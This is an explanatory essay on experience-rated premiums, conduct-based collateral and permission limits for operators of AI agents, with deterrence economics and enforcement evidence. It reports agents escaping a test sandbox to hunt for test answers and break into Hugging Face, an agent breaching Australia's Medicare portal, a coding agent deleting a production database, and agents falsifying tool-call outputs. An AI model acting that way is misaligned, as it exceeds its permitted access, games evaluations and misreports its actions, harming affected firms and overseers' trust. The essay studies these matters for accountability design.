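# Experience rating and conduct-based collateral for operators of autonomous agents

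## What operators of AI agents answer for now, and what would change after an incident

Under experience rating, an insurer sets a customer's price partly by that customer's past losses. Conduct-based collateral applies the same idea to money that a firm sets aside in advance, so a firm with a worse record has to set aside more. American insurers of workplace injuries have used experience rating for about a century, and builders, stockbrokers and doctors all work under arrangements that can become stricter after trouble. Firms that run autonomous AI agents mostly do not work under such arrangements. After an agent causes harm, should its operator pay more for insurance, post more collateral and have less freedom to deploy agents? If so, should a fixed rule trigger these changes, or should they wait until someone decides on them?

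An autonomous agent is software that acts without a person approving each step. It sometimes controls a machine, such as a car. The operator is the firm or person that deploys the agent and answers for its operation. The developer is the firm that built the model or system the agent runs on. One company can be both, but a bank or an airline will typically run its agents on a model rented from another company. An event counts as an incident only after a stated procedure has established that an agent caused harm or broke a rule.

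An operator's premium, collateral or permission could change after an incident. A premium is the price of insurance. Collateral is money or assets that a firm sets aside in advance and that others can take to pay for harm or as a penalty. Permission means what an operator may deploy, where, how widely and with how much human supervision.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint California later filed, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets.

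Very little followed automatically from the incident. Even the rule that seems most applicable, California's frontier AI law, did not apply. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to notify the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, and OpenAI announced its part five days later.

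State officials then chose to take the matter up. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an account from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one on 30 September. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. Bonta is seeking court-ordered changes to those practices, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking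 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, steps that were also voluntary.

Operators have difficulty budgeting for safety because the penalties for an incident are hard to predict. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, 27 of which it had made public. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, and California courts have sometimes counted violations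 by the number of people misled. If that number were a million, the penalties would total $5 billion.

Hugging Face has probably gained least from all this. Civil penalties go to public treasuries, and restitution returns money or property to the people a defendant took it from, which doesn't obviously cover a company whose systems were broken into. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI to sue on. According to *If Your AI Goes Rogue, Must You Pay for the Damages?* (2026), an article from SBAM, a Michigan business association, Hugging Face proposed that OpenAI release a full log of the agents' actions and commit $100 million of computing power to help the platform's community build defences. By early September OpenAI had not committed either way.

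### Who pays today

A person harmed by an agent can sue under ordinary liability law. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. Under product liability, they may not have to prove carelessness if the product was defective, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

Legislators have closed some of the gaps. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The European Union's 2024 revision of its Product Liability Directive brought software and AI systems under strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. Under the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a system or puts its own name on it also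 counts as the manufacturer, so an operator that rebrands a rented agent may take on a developer's liability. Most American states have no liability law specific to AI, according to SBAM.

The law is least clear about how liability is split between developer and operator. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent, or on how careful a developer has to be. Part of the difficulty is factual, because an agent's behaviour depends on both the developer's training and the instructions and access the operator gives it. The Hugging Face case avoids this problem because OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it is a poor guide to the more common situation in which the two are separate.

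Contracts between developers and operators settle much of what the law leaves open, largely in the developer's favour. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. They limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude consequential losses, such as lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has the same 12-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's bills. The cap appears to be current, since ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from a service that tracks such documents, records it in the version dated January 2026 and no change up to late October. Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf,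 and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

Suppose a retailer pays $5,000 a month for access to a model, and its agent wipes a supplier's order records at a cost of $2 million. The supplier can try to sue either company, and because it has no contract with the developer, no cap limits its claim. If it sues the retailer and wins, the retailer owes $2 million. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, the retailer can then recover at most $60,000 from the developer, or 3% of the loss, and it may get nothing if the loss counts as consequential.

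Indemnities can make this worse for the operator. An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay, and the cap in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't apply to indemnities. OpenAI promises to cover its customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and the customer promises to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications. So if the retailer built its agent as an application on OpenAI's model, and the supplier sues OpenAI instead of the retailer, the retailer may still have to cover what OpenAI owes, without limit.

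An operator harmed by an agent it uses may depend on the supplier's goodwill for compensation. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but the company had no obligation to offer one, and a refund need not reflect what the customer lost.

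The US administration has made liability its preferred means of enforcing AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, but it did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to do so.

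Relying on this presents two difficulties. First, legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, noted that Congress was drafting bills. Second, Bessent spoke of creators, but creators' contracts shift much of the cost to operators. A policy of making developers pay would eventually have to address those clauses.

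A lawsuit also settles what a company owes for one past event, usually years later. In the meantime, the company operates on the same terms as before unless a court orders otherwise. Other industries have ways to change those terms directly.

### Three models from other trades

In experience rating, an insurer starts from the average cost of claims in a trade and adjusts it for the customer's own history. For workplace injuries in the United States, a rating bureau compares an employer's claims over about three years with the claims expected of a firm of that kind and size. The result is a multiplier, the experience modification factor, where 1 is average. A worse record raises the premium, and a published formula largely determines by how much. A factor of 1.25 turns a standard premium of $100,000 into $125,000.

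A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay if a firm fails in a duty. Unlike an insured firm, a bonded firm must then repay the surety, so the surety acts more like a lender and examines the firm's finances and history closely before it signs. After a claim, it may charge more, demand collateral or refuse further bonds. Builders in the United States generally need a bond to take on large public works, so a refusal can shut a firm out of that market. A private underwriter makes the decision, using judgment and putting the surety's own money at risk.

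Professional licence discipline works by controlling whether and how someone may practise. A medical board that receives a complaint investigates it, gives the doctor a chance to answer, and may then reprimand the doctor, require supervision, forbid certain procedures, or suspend or revoke the licence. The board is a public body that decides case by case, and the doctor can usually appeal to a court. This is slower than applying a formula, but the board can consider things a formula would miss, such as whether the doctor has already fixed the problem.

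### Price, collateral and permission

A regime for operators of agents could tighten any of the three levers, either to change how operators behave or to make sure there is money for the people their agents harm. The levers do not serve both purposes equally well.

Raising an operator's premium after an incident gives it a reason to prevent the next one. The insurance compensates victims whether or not the premium is based on the operator's record. Both the incentive and the compensation depend on operators being able to buy cover, and several insurers have filed policy forms that exclude some of the risks of autonomous AI.

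Collateral gives the operator something to lose and can be used to pay victims, but it ties up money that the operator might have spent on better safeguards. In a version that Hua and colleagues built for AI agents, the firm that provides an agent registers specific promises, such as that the agent will email only people on a given list, and deposits money behind each one. A user who finds a breach files a claim, an independent verifier checks it against a tamper-evident log, and software releases a preset payment if the claim is upheld. Across three sets of benchmark tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, or 79.8% once the agents logged their actions and permissions in a more structured form. The false positive rate was about 7%. The system works only for rules that a program can check, so it misses much of what can go wrong. The collateral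 is also not conduct-based, because the minimum deposit depends on the size of the promised payout and not on the firm's record.

Limiting an operator's permissions limits how much harm its agent can do. An agent allowed to issue only 100 refunds a day without human review cannot issue 10,000 wrong ones overnight. A regulator can tighten such limits in steps, as California can with driverless cars. Developers already have a private form of this power over operators, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage policies. But they don't have to use it, and a suspended operator can try another developer. Restrictions also don't compensate victims.

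The two purposes can also conflict. A steep rise in premium after an incident gives a solvent operator a good reason to fix its agents, but a struggling operator may drop its insurance if no law requires it. The next person its agents harm may then be unable to collect compensation.

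## Why penalties that depend on past conduct can change behaviour

Economists who study deterrence usually begin with a firm making a single decision, whether to buy a precaution that lowers its chance of causing harm. The firm's expected penalty is the chance of harm multiplied by what it would have to pay, and it buys the precaution if it costs less than the resulting fall in that expected penalty.

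Suppose an operator's agent has a 3% chance each year of destroying $2 million worth of other firms' records. Having staff review the agent's riskier actions would cost $25,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. If the operator has to pay for the whole loss, review saves it an average of $40,000 a year (2% of $2 million), which is more than review costs. This calculation doesn't depend on the operator's past conduct. If courts could always establish what had happened and collect the money, there would be little need for terms that tighten after an incident.

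### Operators that cannot pay

Damages often can't be collected because the firm that caused the harm is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, a firm takes less care as its assets fall, and below some level it takes none.

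Suppose the operator above has only $500,000. Review would still prevent $40,000 of expected harm a year, but it would save the operator only 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, so the operator won't spend $25,000 on it. The operator would need at least $1.25 million to lose before review paid for itself. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. Review would then save this operator the full 3% of $500,000, or $15,000, which is still less than the $25,000 cost.

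Judgment-proof firms also take on too much risky activity, and they have little reason to insure voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne.

A government can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) compared the two and found that how they compare depends largely on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. If the operator's insurer can check whether staff review the agent's actions, a fair premium for full cover is $60,000 without review and $20,000 with it. The $40,000 difference restores the incentive that the operator's lack of assets had removed.

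If the insurer can't check whether an operator carries out review, it has to charge the same premium either way. A fully insured operator then gains nothing from review and will drop it. Economists call this moral hazard. Compulsory insurance can therefore leave a firm less careful than it would have been with only its own assets at risk. The premium itself can also weaken the incentive to take care. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for partial cover against a $1 million liability has only $170,000 left to lose.

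A minimum asset requirement avoids moral hazard because the firm's own money stays at risk, but it shuts out small firms whose business is worthwhile. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. Firms can also move assets out of a court's reach. Shavell found that when insurers cannot observe care, either the asset requirement or insurance may be better, depending on how many worthwhile firms the requirement excludes and how much care the insurance discourages.

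*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applied this reasoning to the developers of the most advanced AI. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argued that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Trout saw considerable potential for insurance to reduce harm from AI, mostly from catastrophic risks, but did not expect this to happen unless governments imposed a carefully designed insurance mandate.

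An insurer can see an operator's claims even when it can't see the operator's precautions. Raising the premium after an incident makes the operator bear part of the cost, which is the main argument for experience rating as an incentive. But the incentive is weak for rare, large losses. Spending $25,000 on review reduces the yearly chance of an incident by only two percentage points, so an incident would have to cost the operator $1.25 million in higher premiums for the review to pay for itself. That is more than 20 years of the full $60,000 premium, and the operator would probably close or drop its cover before paying that much.

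Frequent small incidents are much easier to price. If an agent pays 20 wrong refunds a year and review would halve that number, an increase of $2,500 per incident is enough.

### Putting money or future business at stake

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed using bonds to keep police officers and other officials honest. Officials would pay the bond on taking the job, receive the interest while employed and get the money back on retirement, so honest officials would lose very little. Anyone dismissed for misconduct would forfeit the bond. To deter a $10,000 bribe that has a one in four chance of being discovered, the bond must exceed $40,000.

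A bond of $1.25 million would give the judgment-proof operator a reason to pay for review, and the operator could not move the money out of reach beforehand. But an operator with $500,000 can't post that bond. It could ask a surety to guarantee the bond, but the surety would then face the insurer's problem of judging how careful the operator is. Whoever decides when the operator forfeits the bond also has a reason to rule against the operator if they keep the money.

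An operator also risks losing future profits. A court can't seize the future profits of a company that closes, but a regulator can stop an operator from earning them by restricting its permission to operate. Suppose the agent brings in $300,000 of profit a year. Losing two and a half years of profit would cost the operator $750,000 (ignoring discounting), which together with its $500,000 in assets comes to the necessary $1.25 million. The threat of losing future profits can therefore partly replace a bond without tying up cash, though it is less effective in a market where profits are low.

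### Why a second incident might cost more than the first

None of this yet explains why an operator's terms should depend on its history, since a regulator could impose the same penalty for every incident and set it high enough to make care worthwhile. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, stated the objection that if the first penalty is right for the harm done, and the second offence does the same harm, there is no apparent reason to change the penalty.

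One explanation is that people differ in ways a regulator can't see. For example, a driver may speed partly for acceptable reasons, such as getting to a hospital, and partly for the thrill of endangering others. In a numerical version of this example, speeding does $7,500 of harm. The acceptable gain varies at random between $5,000 and $10,000 from one occasion to the next, taking only those two values, so society should want people to speed only when it is $10,000. The thrill is always worth $15,000 to half the drivers and $25,000 to the other half.

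A fine of $20,000 to $25,000 does not stop the thrill-seekers from speeding without a good reason, while a fine of $30,000 to $35,000 stops the other drivers from speeding even when they have one. The best policy is to charge the lower fine for a first offence and the higher fine for a second, because thrill-seekers are more likely to offend. This produces a net benefit of $1,875 per person over two periods, compared with $1,250 for either fine used throughout.

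The result depends on which trait persists. A flat fine is best if the acceptable gain and the thrill both vary at random, because second offenders are then no different from first offenders. It is also best if both are fixed. If the acceptable gain is fixed and the thrill varies, the fine should sometimes fall for the second offence.

For an operator of agents, the hidden trait is more likely to be carelessness than a desire to cause harm. Suppose 80% of operators are careful and have a 2% chance of an incident each year, and 20% are careless and have a 10% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart expects an annual incident rate of 3.6%. After an operator has an incident, the chance that it is careless rises from 20% to about 56%, and its expected rate rises to 6.4%. A fair premium would therefore rise by almost 80%, purely because the insurer has learned more about the operator. A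 year without incidents is much weaker evidence and lowers the expected rate only to about 3.5%. If the operator has since replaced the agent and the staff who ran it, though, the old incident predicts future incidents less well.

Another argument for using history doesn't rely on hidden differences. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, noted that if a record raises later penalties, someone considering a first offence has to weigh both the immediate penalty and the higher penalty for any later offence. In their model, a repeat offender pays the maximum fine both times, so the fine doesn't rise for any one offender. The benefit of a clean record is that someone caught for the first time in the second period pays less.

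Emons reaches the opposite conclusion in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*. He found that when offenders have limited wealth, the best policy is to take all of it for the first offence and nothing for the second, because this makes the threatened loss for a first offence as large as possible. This is a serious objection to treating a first incident leniently when the operator cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. The objection is less convincing for accidents, because careful operators can have them too, and taking everything after one incident would ruin some of the operators a regulator most wants to keep.

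Offenders may also learn how to avoid detection after being caught. An operator that has been investigated once, for example, knows which logs the investigators read. In *Repeat Offenders*, Mungan (2009) argued for treating repeat offenders more harshly when experience makes them better at avoiding detection.

### Harrington's two groups

Regulators often can't make a first penalty large enough to deter violations, because the law caps their fines or a large fine would bankrupt the firm. The objection to escalating penalties assumes that they can, so it often doesn't apply. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed how a regulator with capped fines and few inspectors can get firms to comply even when the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance. The regulator divides firms into two groups, watches one lightly and the other strictly, and moves firms between them according to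 what inspectors find.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in an experiment where complying cost a firm $200 per round. In the light group, inspectors visited 20% of the time and fined violators $50. In the strict group, they visited 50% of the time and fined violators $300. A firm caught violating in the light group moved to the strict group. A firm that inspectors found complying in the strict group had a 90% chance of moving back. After every round there was a 90% chance of another.

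Judged one round at a time, violating always pays. The expected fine is $10 in the light group and $150 in the strict group, both below $200. Over the whole game, the firm's expected total costs are:

| Firm's plan | Starting in the light group | Starting in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Violate in the light group, comply in the strict group | $599 | $877 |
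| Never comply | $1,000 | $1,500 |

A firm in the strict group does best to comply, even though complying costs $200 and the expected fine is $150. Compliance gives it a 45% chance of returning to the light group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of release), where its remaining costs are nearly $280 lower. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, that prospect is worth about $110, which reduces the net cost of complying to about $90. With a $300 fine, a regulator that ignored history would have to inspect this firm two-thirds of the time to get any compliance.

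A side effect of the method is that firms in the light group violate the rules freely, because they have little to fear there. If the game went on indefinitely, this firm would spend about 31% of its time in the strict group and would comply only then. That is better than never complying, but a regulator who needs every operator to be careful from the start cannot rely on this arrangement.

The chance to return to better terms matters as much as the threat of worse ones. If the chance of release from the strict group after a good inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying while in that group costs the firm $1,737 in total, more than the $1,500 cost of never complying, so the firm stops complying. Permanently bad terms can make an operator less careful, because good conduct no longer earns it better ones.

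A one-way version has a further weakness when inspectors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan describe a model by Joseph Greenberg that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This design sharply reduces violations as long as inspectors are never wrong. But if they sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

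In the experiment, 114 students at Purdue University made these choices for small cash payments. With the numbers above, they complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the strict group, compared with theoretical predictions of 0% and 100%. Violations became more common as compliance became more expensive and as the chance of release fell. So people responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but less sharply than predicted. In research cited in the same paper, inspections at Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

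Other economists have questioned how far the model explains real regulators. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the model's result may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory Dealing* instead suggests that firms comply despite small fines because the regulator overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes an extension in which a firm's group depends on both its record and whether it has adopted cleaner technology. An insurer or regulator could similarly give operators credit for new safeguards after an incident.

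### Repeat violators of US air-pollution rules

The best evidence on what escalation achieves in practice comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency and its state counterparts classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high-priority violator. High-priority status is for serious or repeated violations, and a plant can leave it only by resolving all its outstanding violations.

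The 2018 working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer describes a Texas oil refinery that had committed only low-level violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up, a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals, and regulators classified the refinery as a high-priority violator. When the refinery had a minor release in 2012, similar to its earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because of this status. The refinery returned to ordinary treatment in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

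The data cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Inspectors visited compliant plants in 8.5% of quarters, regular violators in 23.4% and high-priority violators in 39.6%. The average fine per quarter was about $40, $610 and $8,050 respectively. Some of the difference is due to worse violations, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of escalation.

Blundell and colleagues instead built a model of a plant deciding whether to invest in pollution control. They estimated how regulators treat plants with different records, then used plants' actual decisions to infer how costly investment, inspections, fines and high-priority status were to them. For about 96% of plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. These estimates let them simulate how plants would behave if the regulator fined all violators alike.

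Blundell and colleagues estimate that if fines did not escalate but their total stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping pollution at its actual level without escalation would take 519% more in fines. In the working paper, whose estimates differ slightly, removing escalation while holding total fines constant raises the share of plants in high-priority status from 1.3% to 30%. Plants with high investment costs seem to fix problems only when threatened with much larger fines.

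Steeper penalties are not always better. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators would have reduced pollution damage by less than 3%, from $1.51 million to $1.47 million per plant each quarter. Most of the benefit came from penalising persistent violators clearly more than first-time violators, which the EPA already did.

The simulations also help answer the objection about a correctly set first penalty. Fining every violator for the full extra damage it causes would have cut pollution by 13% but raised average fines from about $300 to nearly $55,000 per plant each quarter. Legal caps, bankruptcy and political pressure stop the EPA from imposing fines that large. Escalating penalties achieve a good part of that reduction with far smaller fines.

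A two-period example in an appendix by Blundell and colleagues shows how penalties that depend on past conduct can prompt repairs with smaller fines. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time. A flat fine for each unresolved violation must be at least $125,000 to make the repair worthwhile. The plant then pays for its first violation before it has had any chance to fix it, and pays again if the repair fails. If the regulator instead fined only plants that had a violation and did not attempt a repair, a fine of just over $100,000 would be enough, and no plant that attempted the repair would pay it. For operators of agents, this suggests tying the harshest terms to a failure to fix the cause of an incident, provided that someone can verify the fix.

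The 164% figure should be read with some caution, because it comes from a simulation (no regulator actually switched escalation off) and depends heavily on how much plants' costs are assumed to differ. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, pollution damage rose by only about 21%. They reasonably prefer the larger estimate because the model behind it better matches how often plants invest repeatedly.

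The data have weaknesses too. The researchers could not see investments directly and inferred them mainly from records that a violation had been resolved. For plants that also appeared in Texas records of pollution equipment, 45% of the inferred investments matched a new device within a year. Emissions data covered only some of the plants, and only every third year. The simulations also held inspection policies fixed and did not let plants close in response to tougher treatment.

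For AI agents, the study's most important limitation is that plants in the model invest only after a violation. The study is therefore evidence that escalation gets firms to fix known problems, but it provides little evidence on whether the threat of escalation makes them more careful before anything goes wrong.

### When the incentive fails

The threat of worse terms in future works only if the operator expects to face them. In the example of Harrington's model, the firm in the strict group complies only if the chance of another round is above about 49%. The chance may well be lower for an operator that is close to failure or plans to carry on under a new company name. A start-up with a few months of cash left has little reason to spend money now to avoid a higher premium next year.

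Detection matters just as much. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm stops complying once inspectors visit the strict group less than about 35% of the time. Nobody inspects most operators of agents nearly that often, so incidents often become known only when the operator discloses them. OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents counted in California's complaint. Harsher terms after an incident also give an operator more reason not to disclose it.

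Finally, the operator's care has to substantially affect how often incidents happen. If an incident would cost an operator $1 million, a precaution that cuts its yearly probability from 10% to 5% is worth $50,000 a year, while a precaution that cuts it only to 9% is worth $10,000. When a hidden fault in the developer's model causes the incident, worse terms will do little to improve the operator's precautions, though the operator may respond by using fewer agents or switching to another developer.

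## Establishing that an incident happened and whose record it belongs on

An insurer or regulator can tighten an operator's terms after an incident only if it finds out about the incident. Someone has to detect the incident, report it, verify it, decide who is responsible for it and grade how serious it was. Someone also has to compare the operator's incidents with its exposure, meaning how much its agents do, because a firm running a million tasks will usually have more incidents than one running a thousand.

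### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

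OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify the agency, with up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI was running the agent itself and could search its records. An operator that rents its model and keeps less detailed logs might never notice such a breach.

Delay also affects the operator's terms. If an operator's insurance renews on 1 July and an incident on 19 June only comes to light in September, the operator pays the premium for a clean record for another year, unless the policy lets the insurer adjust it later.

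### What the law makes firms report

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). The law defines incidents narrowly and covers very few firms. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

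New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), allows 72 hours to report an incident. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public will also be able to file reports, according to IRMI, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Illinois has also enacted an incident-reporting law for frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

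If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and had run from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August, both before OpenAI's email of 10 September.

The European Union's AI Act requires operators as well as developers to report serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities immediately. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, so the deadlines have little practical effect yet. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious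 incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

An insurer couldn't build conduct records from the American reports. They come from developers, so they would miss most operators, and the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The first official summary of California's incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of required reports. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed wider incident reporting, along with independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not yet law.

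### Why harsher terms discourage reporting

Motor insurance provides the clearest measurement of how far harsher terms discourage reporting. In 2015 China's insurance regulator began to make past claims count for more in the price of voluntary cover. Before the reform, a driver with one claim in the previous year paid 10% more than a driver with none, and afterwards 15% more. Because the reform reached different regions at different times, *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets* (Li and Zheng, 2024) could compare drivers under the new prices with drivers still under the old ones, using more than 7 million policies.

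Liability claims, which involve damage to someone else and are hard to hide, fell by 28%. Claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52%, with a clear drop in small ones. Li and Zheng attribute about 46% of this larger fall to drivers who still had accidents but paid for the repairs themselves. An insurer that assumed accidents had also fallen by 52% would have overestimated the improvement by almost a factor of two.

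Evidence from Finnish farmers is harder to interpret. From July 1997 their compulsory injury insurance offered a 10% discount for each year without a claim, up to 50%. *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland* (Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues, 2005) found that claims for injuries causing less than 30 days of disability then fell by between 8% and 20%, depending on severity, while claims for longer disabilities did not change significantly. Serious injuries are harder to hide, so this pattern suggests under-reporting. But a claim cost the typical farmer only about 50–100 euros in lost discount, less than the compensation for missing work, so a farmer who hid such an injury would typically have lost money. Rautiainen and colleagues concluded that the discount may also have prevented some injuries.

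Employers can also discourage their workers from claiming. The Institute for Work & Health (2021) surveyed 699 people in British Columbia who reported a work-related injury or illness. Of those who lost at least two days of work, 53.7% did not claim. The most common reasons were not knowing about the benefit or how to apply (40%) and thinking it wasn't worth the time (36%), while 14% mentioned pressure or a fear of getting into trouble. Many injuries would therefore go unreported even if reporting cost employers nothing. Estimates of suppression by employers ranged from 3.7% to 13% of the whole sample, with the lower end more likely. Where workers described suppression, 41% of employers had a bonus scheme for staying accident-free, compared with 6% elsewhere, though the survey can't show that the bonuses caused the suppression.

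An operator whose agent harms one of its own customers is in much the same position as the Chinese drivers. It can quietly refund the customer $500 and keep a clean record. The customer loses nothing, but the insurer doesn't learn that the agent makes this mistake, which may cost far more next time. Harm to strangers is harder to settle quietly, so an insurer can trust a count of incidents reported by outsiders more.

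### Protecting reports and punishing concealment

American aviation encourages pilots to report mistakes by waiving some penalties for those who do. Since the 1970s NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, has collected their reports and removed identifying details. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

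An insurer could similarly leave promptly reported near misses out of an operator's premium while counting any incident that caused harm. This would reveal faults before they did damage, but the premium would then reflect less of what the insurer knows about the operator.

Regulators can also deter concealment. Harry Arthurs, who reviewed Ontario's workplace insurance board, recommended closer monitoring and larger penalties for employers who suppress claims. According to The Safety Mag, Arthurs concluded that non-reporting was widespread, though employers called it rare, and wrote that the board faced "something of a moral crisis".

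Such penalties have to be large when concealment usually works. Suppose a reported incident would add $50,000 to an operator's future premiums, and a concealed one has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case the operator pays the $50,000 plus a penalty. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $450,000, which would take almost everything from the operator with $500,000 in the earlier example. Logs that an operator can't edit would allow much smaller penalties by making discovery more likely. At a 20% chance of discovery, the necessary penalty falls to $200,000.

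### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues built their verifiable agent insurance around such a log. They don't rely on an agent's own account because agents sometimes falsify their records. They cite the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

The system works as follows:

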